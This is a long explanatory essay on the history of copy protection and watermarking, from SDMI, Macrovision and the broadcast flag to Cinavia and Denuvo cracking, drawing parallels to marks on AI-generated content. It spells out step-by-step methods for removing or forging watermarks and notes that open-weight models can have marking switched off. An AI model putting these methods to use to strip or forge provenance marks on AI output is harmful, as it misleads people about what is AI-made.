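It is unclear whether the panel ever tested the Princeton attacks properly. The team had not yet sent in its documentation, and it gave up the prize because accepting it meant signing away the right to discuss the findings. Craver and colleagues note that both of their attacks on C passed SDMI's listening test. They expected that, with enough protected music to practise on, they could reduce the damage from their other attacks to the level the watermarks caused.

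SDMI was right that sound quality matters, since anyone can destroy a watermark by destroying the song. But it judged quality using "golden ears", listeners chosen for their acute hearing, while people who traded MP3s had already accepted some loss of quality. According to Chiariglione, SDMI suspended the work because golden ears noticed all of the submitted technologies. Verance's mark had escaped defeat by one vote under the same standard, which it also failed to meet.

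### The letter to Felten

The Princeton paper passed peer review for the Information Hiding Workshop, held in Pittsburgh in late April 2001. On 9 April Matthew Oppenheim, secretary of the SDMI Foundation and a senior vice president of the RIAA, wrote to Felten. In *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter*, Oppenheim (2001) argued that the agreement entrants had clicked through allowed attacks only on the sample files, and that publishing the results could expose the team to action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Verance's mark was already in commercial use on DVD-Audio discs, and the paper might help people remove it. Oppenheim asked Felten to withdraw the paper and ensure that the workshop's copies were destroyed. He copied the letter to the workshop's programme chair, the commanding officer of the naval laboratory where the chair worked, and Princeton's general counsel.

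On 26 April, Felten told the workshop that the team would not present its paper, in a short statement that shared the paper's title, *Reading Between the Lines* (Felten 2001). Oppenheim then announced that SDMI had never intended to sue, a claim an eWeek columnist found unbelievable.

In June the researchers sued, asking the court to rule that they could publish their paper. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supported them, and the computing association USENIX joined as a plaintiff. Sherman (2001), in *Statement by RIAA's Cary Sherman*, called the suit "inexplicable" because the RIAA had no objection to the paper. In a letter to the judge, the RIAA (2001) said the same and promised a motion to dismiss. The court dismissed the case that November for lack of standing, which requires a real or imminent injury.

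By then, Scott Craver had presented the paper at USENIX's security conference in Washington in August 2001, less than four months after the cancelled talk. IT World Canada reported that Felten called this only a partial victory, because the same organisations would probably keep trying to suppress such work. The RIAA's general counsel later described the letter as a mistake, according to CBS News.

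### Learning a mark from its detector

The Princeton team used the oracle mainly to confirm attacks that they had worked out from the clips. In the basic form of the oracle attack, someone with enough queries can extract the mark from the detector's answers alone. Ingemar Cox and Jean-Paul Linnartz wrote about this kind of tampering in 1998, and *Copy Protection for DVD Video* (Bloom, Cox and colleagues, 1999) listed it among the known threats as "sensitivity analysis".

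A simple image watermark shows how it works. The designer picks a secret pattern *w*, which has a value of +1 or −1 for each of the picture's *N* pixels, and adds a faint copy of it to the picture. To check a picture *x*, the detector multiplies each pixel's value by the pattern's value at that point and adds up the results:

score = *x*₁*w*₁ + *x*₂*w*₂ + … + *x*ₙ*w*ₙ

In an unmarked picture, the pluses and minuses roughly cancel, so the score is close to zero. In a marked picture, the added pattern matches the detector's copy of it, which raises the score. The detector reports a mark if the score reaches a set threshold.

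The attacker has a marked picture and a detector, and doesn't know *w*:

1. Blend the picture with plain grey, a little at a time, until the detector just stops reporting a mark. The score is now a hair below the threshold.
2. Brighten one pixel slightly. If the detector reports a mark again, the pattern is +1 at that pixel. If it doesn't, the pattern is −1.
3. Put that pixel back and do the same with the next one, until every pixel is done.
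4. Subtract the pattern from the original marked picture.

For a pattern with 10,000 values this takes roughly 10,000 queries, or under three hours at one query a second, and the cleaned picture looks as good as the original. Guessing the whole pattern at once would mean searching 2^10,000 possibilities. The attacker can learn the secret one piece at a time because a watermark detector has to tolerate small changes to the picture. A good cipher prevents this kind of piecemeal guessing, because a key with one wrong bit produces the same useless noise as a key with every bit wrong.

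Commercial marks are more complicated than this one, and an attacker may not know what kind of pattern to look for, but this protects the marks less than one might expect. A later contest gave entrants three marked images, three months and online access to the detector for an unknown watermark. Craver, Atakli and Yu (2007), in *Reverse-Engineering a Watermark Detector Using an Oracle*, defeated the watermark while keeping the highest average image quality of any entrant in the contest's first phase. They then generalised their approach into methods for working out an unknown algorithm by feeding its detector specially made images.

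SDMI's own oracle was slow, and a failed result could mean either that the mark had survived or that the sound had become too bad. In a list of questions and answers, which Horns (2000) forwarded to a cryptography mailing list in *Statement Regarding the SDMI Challenge*, the Princeton team pointed out that the finished system would have helped attackers far more. Every buyer of an SDMI player would have owned a fast detector and could have queried it as often as they liked. The player would also have contained the method for finding the mark, so a skilled owner could have taken it apart and extracted the method, as people had done with the keys in DVD software. The team objected to systems in which the attacker owns the detector, but did not think that watermarking was hopeless in general.

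Defenders have since tried to detect the probing itself. In *Smart Detection of Line-Search Oracle Attacks*, Tondi, Comesaña-Alfaro and colleagues (2017) designed a second layer of detection that examines queries for signs of an attack, and studied how an attacker who knows about it might respond. This would help less in a music player, because the owner can wipe its memory or buy another one. Restricting who may use a detector, as the European Code allows for AI text, also limits the attack.

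### Moving a mark to something else

In January 2000, eight months before the SDMI challenge, *Watermark copy attack* (Kutter, Voloshynovskyy and Herrigel, 2000) showed that an attacker could also put a mark where it did not belong. The copy attack requires no key, detector or knowledge of the watermarking method.

A watermark resembles faint noise, which ordinary filters can separate from a picture. The attacker filters the marked picture to estimate the unmarked original, then subtracts that estimate from the marked picture to estimate the mark. The attacker adjusts the estimated mark to suit a second picture, making it stronger in busy areas where the eye will miss it, and adds it to that picture. Kutter and colleagues tried this on commercial and non-commercial schemes and found it very effective.

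For copy protection, this sort of forgery was mostly a nuisance. Someone could put a "do not copy" mark on a home video, and the owner's recorder would then refuse to copy it. Forgery was a greater threat to SDMI, because an intact fragile mark let a song through. A pirate who restored that mark after compression would in effect have forged the label's approval. Craver and colleagues noticed that the challenge never tested this attack, because SDMI had asked entrants only to remove marks.

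An AI provenance mark is even more vulnerable. If someone copies the mark from a generated picture onto a real photograph of, say, a police beating, a detector will report the photograph as AI-made. One defence is to make the mark depend on the picture, so that the detector rejects a copied mark because it doesn't match its new picture. This adds another requirement to a mark that already has to be invisible and hard to remove.

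### Labels, device makers and computer firms

SDMI had trouble before anyone attacked its watermarks. In April 2000 Chiariglione opened a meeting in Los Angeles by scolding the members at length for lack of progress. According to Jones (2000) in *SDMI*, he complained of the "veto power" some industries were using against business models they disliked. SDMI worked by consensus, which its spokesman Paul Jessop later described as close to unanimity, so any powerful group could stop a proposal.

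Levy writes that the labels hoped for near-perfect protection, while the technology companies thought perfection impossible and wanted to start selling devices with enough protection to "keep honest people honest". Electronics makers had resisted a proposal to ban MP3 files from SDMI devices. Their resistance was reasonable, because MP3 players were already on sale and there would have been very little music to play on a device that blocked MP3s.

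The labels also disagreed about how protected music should work. Chiariglione argued in June 1999 that it had to play on any device, as MP3s did, and that SDMI should therefore choose common formats. Most of the members who spoke up opposed him. He suspected that a large label might prefer a "walled garden", in which its music played only on certain devices and entry was expensive for newcomers. An executive at BMG, a major label, gave the trade magazine TWICE a different explanation: antitrust law made it very difficult for labels to back a single system together, and they had been slow to choose even their own.

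SDMI's rules were voluntary, so members hedged. One member told Jones that companies said publicly that they supported SDMI while preparing products for a market without it. *A Few Words With SDMI Head* (King, 2000) reported that by July 2000 only Sony had built the portable-device standard into a player, and that customers had not taken to it.

Levy defended this rivalry, arguing that competing systems might confuse buyers for a while but would push companies to develop something better than a committee could pick in advance. Levy also conceded that the delay might ruin the established labels, because customers already liked MP3. The second prediction held up better. By 2002, CBS News found, songs from one label-backed download service would not work with another's software, and neither service's songs would play on a Rio or an iPod.

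SDMI suspended its deliberations in May 2001 after a meeting in Amsterdam. In a statement quoted by TWICE, it said there was no consensus for "any combination of the proposed technologies". Jessop insisted that nobody was talking of dissolving the group, and members were to return in September with new ideas, but SDMI never adopted a second-stage technology. Jessop's explanation was that the members could not agree, and Chiariglione's was that listeners with exceptional hearing could hear the marks. The two are broadly compatible, since an audible watermark is easy for members to veto, especially those already selling MP3 players.

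The European marking duty does not allow AI providers to leave their outputs unmarked, which was the option SDMI's members used most. But providers still choose their own watermarks, and a detector that recognises all of them requires the kind of agreement that SDMI failed to reach.

### Galaxy and Millennium

Film studios, electronics makers and computer companies were meanwhile trying to agree on a watermark for DVD. Discs already carried digital flags such as "copy never" and "copy once", but anyone could strip those from the file, and they were lost when a player converted the film to an analogue signal. A watermark could carry the same instructions in the picture. Recorders would not copy a film marked "copy never", and players would not play one on an unencrypted recordable disc.

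The film industry had a much better way than SDMI to make manufacturers adopt watermark detection. Manufacturers needed a CSS licence to make devices that played encrypted DVDs, and the licence could require a watermark detector. The working group behind the plan aimed only to prevent casual copying and did not expect to stop determined hackers.

Eleven companies answered the group's call for proposals in 1997, and seven proposals survived the first tests. Hitachi, IBM, NEC, Pioneer and Sony then formed the Galaxy group. Tech Monitor reported that this left Philips, Macrovision and Digimarc with the only rival proposal. These three became known as the Millennium group.

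The arguments were largely about who would bear the cost. Studios would benefit from the watermark, but drive makers would have to build in the detectors, and they would offer only the space left over on their existing chips. That space held about 30,000 logic gates, too few to store one complete frame of video. Bloom and colleagues explain that this limit weakened the watermark, because a pirate can disguise a mark by resizing the picture, and a detector normally needs a large memory for video frames to find the right scale again.

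The companies also disagreed about where to put the detector in a computer. A detector in the disc drive would be hard to tamper with, but it would make every drive more complex. A detector in the playback software could share the decoder's work and would be easier to upgrade, but the owner could play pirated films with a second program that had no detector.

That 1999 paper, written partly by people who worked for the competing camps, records that they could not agree on how to turn "copy once" into "copy no more" after the first recording. One option was for recorders to add a second, cheaper watermark, which would have put a device for making marks in every home, along with the detector. The other was a cryptographic "ticket" that travelled with the film. Broadcasters and equipment makers would have had to preserve the ticket in every future format.

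They also suggested that a company could counter removal tools by inventing the likely methods of removing its watermark and patenting them, so that anyone who sold a remover would infringe a patent. Macrovision had already done this successfully with its analogue protection for videotapes.

Both proposals passed the tests run by the DVD Copy Control Association, the body that licensed CSS, but the association suspended the bidding in January 2000. *Galaxy And Millennium Groups Agree To Combine Efforts To Provide Video Watermarking* (Widescreen Review, April 2001) reported that the rivals had agreed to merge their technologies after more than a year of negotiations. IBM was no longer among them, and the remaining seven companies planned to bid together in a new round, which the association hoped to complete by September 2001.

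Bloom and colleagues had attributed the difficulty to the conflicting goals of the film, electronics and computer industries. The merger resolved only the quarrel between suppliers and gave drive makers no reason to want detectors. The delay also made the job harder, because millions of people were buying DVD players that would ignore any mark the industry later chose. Around 2005 Doërr and Dugelay, in *Collusion Issue in Video Watermarking*, still considered watermarking far from being part of the systems companies used to control copying. They suggested that researchers had spent too much effort on making marks survive ordinary processing and had almost ignored deliberate attacks.

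## Rules that made devices obey a mark: SCMS, Macrovision, the broadcast flag and Cinavia

A statute or a licence can oblige manufacturers to build a detector, something neither SDMI nor the groups behind the DVD watermark ever did. Congress imposed such a requirement on digital audio recorders in 1992 and on videotape recorders in 1998. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, tried to impose one on television receivers in 2003, and the licence for Blu-ray players later required them to detect a watermark in film soundtracks. Each rule covered one kind of device, and people who wanted to copy something could usually find another kind.

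### Copy bits on digital tape

The digital recorders that reached shops in the 1980s could make a copy of a copy that sounded as good as the CD. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 responded with a compromise that let people copy music for private use but required makers of digital recorders to pay a royalty, generally 2% of the wholesale price. Section 1002 of the Act, reproduced in Stanford's *Chapter 10. Digital Audio Recording Devices and Media*, also banned the import, manufacture or distribution of digital audio recorders that lacked the Serial Copy Management System (SCMS) or an equivalent.

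SCMS allowed copies but not copies of copies. A digital recording carried a few bits of data next to the sound, which indicated whether anyone claimed copyright and whether the recording was an original. The recorder read the bits and acted on them:

| Bits in the source | What the recorder did |
|---|---|
| No copyright claimed | Copied it, with no limit on further copies |
| Copyright claimed, original | Copied it and marked the result as a copy |
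| Copyright claimed, copy | Refused |
| No bits at all | Copied it and marked the result as an original |

SCMS put no limit on first-generation copies, so the owner of a CD could make a hundred of them. The bigger weakness was that recorders treated a copy as an original if anything had dropped its copy-control bits.

Computers dropped them. The Act covered devices whose recording function had the "primary purpose" of copying music, and a computer's primary purpose is to run programs. A computer was therefore exempt however many songs its owner copied with it. When the RIAA sued over the Rio, the portable MP3 player it had failed to keep off the market, the appeal turned on whether the same exemption covered a player that took its music from a computer. O’Scannlain (1999), in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc*, the appeal court's opinion, worked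 through the Act's definitions:

1. A digital audio recorder copies a "digital musical recording", either directly or from a transmission.
2. A digital musical recording is an object that holds only sounds and material incidental to them, such as a CD or a digital tape.
3. The Rio could copy only from a computer's hard drive, which also holds programs and other files.
4. A hard drive is therefore not a digital musical recording, and copying from one is not recording a transmission, so the Act did not cover the Rio.

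The trial judge had worried that this reading would make the law ineffective, because anyone could escape it by passing music through a computer. O'Scannlain accepted that this might be true, but thought that the Act "seems to have been expressly designed to create this loophole". The Senate's report on the bill had said it would not cover the typical personal computer.

Putting SCMS in the Rio would have achieved nothing. MP3 files generally carried no copy bits, so a Rio with SCMS would have accepted every file and marked it as an original that could be copied again. The Rio on sale could not send its files to any other device, so, as O'Scannlain pointed out, it allowed less copying than SCMS did.

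Makers of digital tape and MiniDisc recorders still had to obey SCMS, but this mattered less each year as their customers moved to computers and escaped it without having to attack it. Signed metadata on an AI picture could lose its effect in the same way.

### A fault that recorders had to keep

Macrovision, an American company, began protecting videotapes in the mid-1980s by exploiting a circuit that video recorders already had. This circuit, the automatic gain control, measured the strength of an incoming signal from timing pulses outside the visible picture and adjusted the recording level accordingly. Macrovision added false pulses to the same part of the signal, some far brighter than normal. The gain control responded as if the whole picture were too strong and turned it down, so the copy came out dark or kept fading and brightening. Most television sets adjusted their levels differently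 and showed the original tape normally.

This worked only while manufacturers kept using that kind of gain control. If a company improved the circuit, even if it wasn't thinking of piracy, its recorders would make good copies. Congress closed this gap in 1998 with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. From April 2000, section 1201(k) in title 17 of the U.S. Code (2011) banned making, importing or selling a VHS recorder unless it refused to record a protected signal or recorded a visibly degraded picture. From the day it became law, the Act also barred manufacturers from redesigning a model that responded to Macrovision so that it no longer did.

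The section exempted several groups:

- professional recorders, which businesses used to make and distribute copies
- second-hand machines, if they had been legal when new and nobody had modified them to defeat the protection
- Beta recorders, and 8mm recorders other than camcorders, until yearly American sales reached 1,000 and 20,000 respectively
- camcorders, for anything that came in through the lens.

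The last exemption left the analogue hole open by statute, because a camcorder pointed at a television did not have to respond to copy protection. The definition of a recorder also covered only machines that recorded an analogue signal on magnetic tape, so a computer that digitised the signal and stored it on a hard drive fell outside the duty, much as it had under the 1992 Act.

Congress also limited how the studios could use Macrovision. They could apply it to pre-recorded tapes and discs and to pay-per-view programmes. On subscription channels they could block only copies made from a viewer's recording, and they could not use it to stop people recording free television. Under the U.S. Code, a company that used Macrovision where the section did not allow it committed an "act of circumvention" for the purpose of calculating damages.

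People who wanted copies anyway could buy a small, cheap box, often advertised as a "video stabiliser", that sat between two recorders and replaced the false pulses with normal ones. The pulses were outside the picture, so removing them did not harm the film. Technically, the boxes defeated Macrovision completely. But the studios kept paying for it while the boxes were on sale, which is the best reason to think Macrovision still deterred households from copying. Good figures on how many copies it prevented are hard to find.

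The boxes did less damage than DeCSS, partly because somebody had to manufacture, ship and advertise each one, which gave Macrovision a seller to sue under its patents. The buyer also needed two recorders, and copying took as long as the film lasted. The result was a slightly blurry tape that was no easier to share than any other. Most people could rent the film again for a few dollars, so a household of casual removers might well have decided not to bother. Tools that remove AI marks are software, which costs nothing to copy and can come from a seller no court can reach, so AI marks probably won't have the same advantages.

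### A flag on free television

Digital television in the United States was broadcast unencrypted, so the studios could not control receivers by withholding keys or setting licence terms. They asked instead for a broadcast flag, a code in the signal marking programmes that receivers should not redistribute. The flag did not scramble the signal, and a receiver that ignored it would have worked normally, so the scheme depended entirely on a rule requiring receivers to obey the flag.

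The FCC adopted a broadcast flag rule in November 2003. It required every device able to receive digital broadcasts and made on or after 1 July 2005 to recognise the flag and act on it. Older receivers were exempt. The judges who later reviewed the rule summarised the FCC's reasoning in *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (FindLaw). The FCC believed that mass redistribution of television over the internet was not imminent but was coming, and that without protection the studios would keep their best programmes off free television. Opponents replied that technical limits made redistribution on that scale unlikely and that the flag would not protect much. Thousands of members of the public objected. Two commissioners dissented in part, and one of their reasons was that broadcasters could flag material already in the public domain.

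Nine organisations representing libraries and consumers took the FCC to court. To show the rule would injure somebody, they submitted a statement from a librarian at North Carolina State University, whose library was helping a professor put short clips of a Spanish-language talk show online for distance students. The flag would probably have blocked the clips, and the FCC didn't dispute that the library was acting lawfully.

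The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit struck down the broadcast flag rule in May 2005 without deciding whether it was good policy. No statute expressly authorized the rule, so the FCC had relied on its "ancillary" power. To use that power, the agency must be regulating a subject within its general authority over communication by wire and radio, and the rule must reasonably support one of the duties Congress gave it. The rule failed the first condition because the flag had no effect until a broadcast was complete, and the court held that the FCC had authority over a receiver only while the device was receiving a broadcast.

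The ruling came less than two months before the deadline. The FCC had already approved thirteen technologies to carry out the rule, according to the Federalist Society, and a senator noted at a later U.S. Senate hearing that manufacturers had begun building compliant devices. Congress considered giving the FCC the power it lacked but never did, so nobody found out how viewers would have responded to the flag. The exemption for older receivers suggests that they might first have kept or bought those. The EU's legislature enacted the AI marking duty itself, so a court could not strike it down on the same ground.

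### Encryption instead of a flag

American broadcasters have since turned to encryption, which needs no rule about receivers. ATSC 3.0, marketed as NextGen TV, is a newer, voluntary broadcast standard that includes a system for encrypting programmes. According to the FCC's *Fifth Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2025), stations had launched ATSC 3.0 in more than 90 markets, which together hold over 70% of the country's population. The keys come from the ATSC 3.0 Security Authority (A3SA), a private body founded by the big networks and a group of station owners. Manufacturers that want their receivers to show encrypted channels must accept A3SA's terms, just as makers of DVD players had to accept the CSS licence.

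The best-known device that cannot decrypt the protected channels is the HDHomeRun, a SiliconDust box that receives broadcasts and passes them to other devices around the home. It went on sale in 2020 as the first ATSC 3.0 receiver box, and in 2025 the FCC described it as the best-selling one on Amazon. The broadcasters blame its chip, which comes from a subsidiary of the Chinese company Huawei, and the lack of a required licence. SiliconDust says A3SA invented the requirements seven months after several of SiliconDust's players had passed certification. Even the official NextGen TV logo doesn't guarantee that a device can show encrypted channels, because the logo and the keys come from separate programmes.

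Thousands of viewers complained to the FCC, many of them early buyers whose equipment had worked until their local stations switched encryption on. Consumer groups argue that a private body now decides which devices may receive broadcasts on the public airwaves. A3SA replies that encryption protects programmes from piracy and uses the same technology as streaming services. The FCC has asked for comment on several possible responses, including rules on what viewers may record, similar to the limits Congress put on Macrovision. It has also asked whether an encrypted signal still counts as "broadcasting", which American law defines as transmission intended for the public.

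The dispute was still going in late 2026. In June, A3SA rejected a claim by the station owner Weigel that the new system endangered emergency alerts, and blamed the way two devices handled the encryption (Winslow, 2026, *A3SA Disputes Weigel Assertions that NextGen TV Threatens EAS*). In August, the FCC was still considering its next move (Kurz, 2026, *Will FreeCast Announcement Muddy the ATSC 3.0 R&O Waters?*), and it does not appear to have settled the encryption question since.

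SiliconDust then asked for stations to lift encryption during a nationwide alert test on 17 November. An industry alliance for emergency warnings called the request inappropriate. It said a few thousand boxes were affected, compared with 18 million receivers verified to handle encryption (Kurz, *AWARN*, 2026). SiliconDust said afterwards that three services had lifted their encryption for the test but most had not (*Silicondust*, Radio & Television Business Report, 2026).

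Most people who cannot decrypt the new signal can still watch the main channels, because stations must also transmit them in the older standard. The FCC has proposed ending that requirement. If it does, a device without keys will be much less useful, and manufacturers will have a stronger reason to accept A3SA's terms than they could have had under any flag.

### A mark in the soundtrack

Cinavia combined a watermark with this kind of licence. Verance, the company whose mark SDMI had chosen in 1999, developed it for film soundtracks and released it in 2010. The film studios wanted it for copies that AACS, the encryption on Blu-ray discs, could not deal with, such as films recorded in a cinema or decrypted and burned onto a blank disc. These copies are not encrypted, but they still contain the soundtrack and its watermark.

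Cinavia's mark consists of small shifts in the timing of sound waves, at frequencies people can hear. A mark outside the normal range would soon disappear, because MP3 and similar formats save space by discarding what listeners won't notice, and loudspeakers and microphones reproduce very high and very low sounds badly. A copy has to preserve voices and music for anyone to want it, and the mark shares their frequencies.

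It also carries only about three bits every 15 seconds. At the usual 48,000 samples a second, that spreads each bit over some 240,000 samples of sound, so the detector can still read the mark when background noise or a cheap microphone spoils many of those samples. Verance said the mark would survive compression, re-recording through a microphone and speed changes of up to 10%.

A player with a Cinavia detector checks the soundtrack for two kinds of mark. If it finds the mark for cinema soundtracks, it stops playback, because the film must have come from a cinema recording. If it finds the mark for discs sold to consumers, it looks for the matching AACS key on the disc. If the key is missing, it mutes the sound, whether the copy was pirated or made by someone who owned the original disc. In both cases the player shows a message referring the viewer to Cinavia's website.

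Cinavia detection became compulsory through private licensing, without a statute. Manufacturers could not make a Blu-ray player without an AACS licence, and the final licence agreements of June 2009 required Cinavia detection. It became compulsory for all new consumer players in 2012. Software updates added it to some older machines, including Sony's PlayStation 3, and owners who refused updates risked being unable to play new discs. Verance charged manufacturers between $10,000 and $300,000 for a licence, and studios paid $50 for each soundtrack and four cents a disc.

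### How long it lasted, and why

The first workarounds for Cinavia left the mark in place but stopped player software on a computer from reacting to it. The sellers of AnyDVD HD and a similar program, DVDFab, were offering them by early 2013. In August 2013 a rival company, DVD-Ranger, published a method for removing the mark. Its program found the marked stretches of sound the way a player would and cut them out, leaving audible gaps that it tried to fill. A few months later people reported success using free audio software to lower the pitch of the whole soundtrack by 13%, just past the 10% change of speed that Verance had designed the mark to survive. The drop is more than two semitones, which anyone who knows the actors' voices will hear.

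A tool for removing Cinavia therefore took about three years to appear, compared with two and a half for CSS. Cinavia's more impressive advantage was that the early removers damaged the sound, while DeCSS gave its users the film exactly as it was on the disc.

Part of the explanation is technical. Every DVD player contained the instructions for undoing CSS, but a Blu-ray player only has to find Cinavia, not remove it. Taking a detector apart reveals where the mark is, but not what the soundtrack was like without it. DVD-Ranger could find the mark, but had to cut holes in the soundtrack to remove it. The detector was also awkward to use for an oracle attack, because it reacted only after a stretch of the film had played.

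Lack of demand for removing the mark may explain just as much. Unlike CSS, which kept Linux users from playing their own discs, Cinavia affected only people who played copies on a licensed Blu-ray player. Verance's earlier mark, on DVD-Audio discs, supports this explanation. Few people bought the discs, and a free program for neutralising the mark apparently came out only in July 2009, almost nine years after the SDMI challenge. How long a mark lasts therefore doesn't show, on its own, whether the mark was strong or hardly anyone needed to remove it.

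Most people who saw the Cinavia message could get around it more easily by switching players than by removing the mark. The licence bound only the makers of Blu-ray players. Free player programs on computers had no detector, and neither did many of the cheap boxes that played video files on a television, so a copied film that went silent on a PlayStation played normally on those, with the mark still intact in its soundtrack. AI marking laws put their main duty on the generator instead of the player, so the corresponding workaround is to use a generator that adds no mark, such as an open-weight model whose user has switched the marking off.

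## What protection gained and what it cost: Denuvo in PC games and copy-protected CDs

PC game publishers pay for copy protection that they expect someone to break. The best-known product is Denuvo, from an Austrian company of the same name, which first appeared in the football game *FIFA 15* in September 2014. The company grew out of the developer of SecuROM, an older protection that many players disliked. The anti-piracy firm Irdeto bought Denuvo in 2018.

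Online shops such as Steam, the main one for PC games, check that a player has bought a game, but a skilled programmer can find that check in the game's code and delete it. Denuvo makes this much harder. It activates the game over the internet when the player first starts it, and further checks hidden in the game's code test the activation as the game runs. A cracker, someone who removes protection from software, has to disable those checks without breaking the game. The checks run on the customer's own computer, as the DVD software did, so they can only delay a cracker.

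Irdeto, which sells Denuvo, argues that the time before a game is cracked is valuable because sales come early. TechPowerUp reports Irdeto's estimate that up to 80% of a highly anticipated game's sales come in the first 14 days, and half of those in the first four. That 80% is a maximum, and Irdeto has a commercial interest in the estimate. Irdeto also counted 355,664 downloads of a big sports game without anti-tamper protection in the two weeks after crackers broke it on release day. Nobody knows how many of the downloaders would otherwise have bought the game.

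### Time to the first crack

The time between a game's release and its first full crack has varied enormously, both before Denuvo and since:

| Game | Protection | Year of release | First full crack |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Splinter Cell: Chaos Theory* | StarForce | 2005 | 424 days after release |
| *Spore* | SecuROM | 2008 | 4 days before release |
| *Middle-earth: Shadow of War* | Denuvo | 2017 | 2 days after release |
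| *Metro Exodus* | Denuvo | 2019 | within 5 days |
| *Doom: The Dark Ages* | Denuvo | 2025 | more than 7 months after release |
| *Resident Evil Requiem* | Denuvo | 2026 | 41 days after release |
| *Lego Batman: Legacy of the Dark Knight* | Denuvo | 2026 | release day |
| *Assassin's Creed Black Flag Resynced* | Denuvo | 2026 | before release |

When crackers cracked *Shadow of War* in two days, TechPowerUp remarked that Denuvo was falling almost as fast as Steam's own protection. The crack of *Metro Exodus*, covered in TechPowerUp's *Denuvo 5.6, Used in Both Metro Exodus and Far Cry New Dawn*, suggested the same. But Denuvo recovered, and nobody fully cracked a Denuvo game from 2025 until *Doom: The Dark Ages* in 2026 (Flores, 2026, *A Denuvo Game From 2025 Has Been Cracked*).

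Better engineering may explain part of the recovery, but very few people could crack Denuvo at all. One of them, known as Empress, was active until 2023 and later announced a retirement, citing poor health and disillusionment. Empress's absence may account for some of the years in which publishers saw few cracks.

The quiet period ended in late 2025, when two groups, MKDev and DenuvOwO, developed a bypass that leaves Denuvo inside the game but stops its checks from working. Crackers have to remove Denuvo from each game separately, but pirates could reuse the bypass across games. By the spring of 2026, pirates had cracked or bypassed every single-player game that Denuvo protected, apart from virtual-reality titles, according to Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo has been cracked in all single-player games it previously protected*. Users of the early bypass had to switch off most of Windows' security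 features and trust software written by pirates, though later versions required less.

People who didn't want to take that risk could wait for a full crack from an anonymous cracker called voices38. The wait was 41 days for *Resident Evil Requiem* (Flores, 2026, *A Denuvo Game From 2026 Has Been Fully Cracked By Pirates*). By 22 May it had fallen to zero, with *Lego Batman* cracked on day one (Flores, 2026, *Lego Batman Is The First Day One Denuvo Game Cracked In 2026*). A cracked copy of the *Black Flag* remake was circulating before the game's 9 July release, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). In September, crackers broke six Denuvo games in 24 hours (Corsetti, 2026, *Mortal Kombat is 1 of 6 Denuvo games cracked in 24 hours*).

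Denuvo and the publisher 2K Games reportedly responded by making several games, including *NBA 2K26*, check in with Denuvo's servers every 14 days. The bypass could not imitate the server's reply, although a full crack could remove the check. Buyers who travel a lot or have a poor connection may now be unable to play, and a server failure could lock out every buyer.

In September 2026 Denuvo also sued the cracker voices38 in California over 26 games. Van der Sar believes this was its first suit against a cracker in an American court (*Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*). DenuvOwO closed down that month, apparently because of the lawsuit (Tagliaferri, 2026, *Causa di Irdeto, DenuvOwO chiude i battenti*). By late November, when voices38 had just released another crack, Denuvo still didn't know who the cracker was, despite demanding identifying information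 from Discord, Reddit and Valve, Steam's owner (Van der Sar, *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto*).

### What a crack costs a publisher

William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, estimated the damage in *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games*, published in *Entertainment Computing*. The paper covers 86 Denuvo games released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Publishers rarely disclose sales, so Volckmann used the number of new user reviews on Steam as a substitute, combined for single-player games with the average number of people playing, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*.

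Comparing cracked games with uncracked ones would be misleading if crackers targeted the best-selling games first, so Volckmann looked for traits that predicted a quick crack. TechSpot reports that price, popularity, genre and style of play did not predict one, provided that cracking groups were interested in the game at all. Volckmann could therefore treat the timing of a crack as more or less random and use it to estimate piracy's effect on sales.

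In each week after a crack, revenue was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been, so the loss over a game's whole life depends on how much of its revenue is still to come when it is cracked. The middle column below gives Volckmann's estimates of that loss, as reported in WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024). Dividing them by 19% gives the approximate shares of revenue still to come, shown on the right.

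| When crackers succeed | Loss of total revenue | Revenue still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Release week | about 20% | nearly all |
| Six weeks after release | about 5% | about a quarter |
| Twelve weeks after release | close to zero | almost none |

Suppose a hypothetical game would earn $50 million if nobody cracked it. A crack in the release week would cost the publisher about $10 million, and a crack at six weeks would cost $2.5 million. Protection that lasts the first six weeks is therefore worth about $7.5 million. The next six weeks add at most $2.5 million, and protection after that is worth almost nothing. Denuvo can be a sensible purchase even if it is cracked in the third month.

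According to TechSpot, Volckmann found that Denuvo protected an average of about 15% of total revenue across the sample. Heise's *Games* describes the 15% as the average loss in the first twelve weeks, and gives a median of 20%. Either way, this is a lot of money for a big publisher. Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* reports that Volckmann still saw little justification for keeping Denuvo longer than three months, because players dislike it and it can have technical side effects. According to KitGuru, most publishers that remove it wait about a year.

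Every game in the sample had Denuvo, so the study compares working protection with broken protection. It cannot show how many people refused to buy a game because it had Denuvo, so the 20% is not the net gain from using it. The substitutes for sales could also mislead. If people who switch to pirated copies are unusually keen reviewers, for instance, reviews will fall by more than sales. Publishers also chose which games to protect, so the estimates may not hold for a small game that few people want to pirate.

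The bigger problem now is that the 20% estimate covers an earlier period. Until 2022, a player who wanted a free copy could not tell whether a crack would take a week or a year, and some presumably gave up and paid. A player who expects a crack on release day has less reason to pay, so the loss in 2026 could exceed 20%. At the same time, Denuvo no longer reliably prevents that loss. Galaxus, a retailer's magazine, points out that if a bypass is available before launch, Denuvo can no longer be justified as a way to delay piracy, and only its disadvantages remain, such as the computing power it takes from paying customers.

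### Sony BMG's hidden software

Denuvo's side effects are mild compared with those of Sony BMG's copy protection. In 2005, the record company sold about 22 million music CDs whose copy protection made customers' computers less secure.

Sony BMG could not encrypt the music on its copy-protected CDs because ordinary CD players had to be able to play them. Instead, each disc carried a program to interfere with copying, which installed itself when someone put the disc in a computer. The program was XCP on about two million discs and MediaMax on the other 20 million. The licence agreement that came with XCP did not mention the program. MediaMax installed itself on Windows even if the user rejected the agreement.

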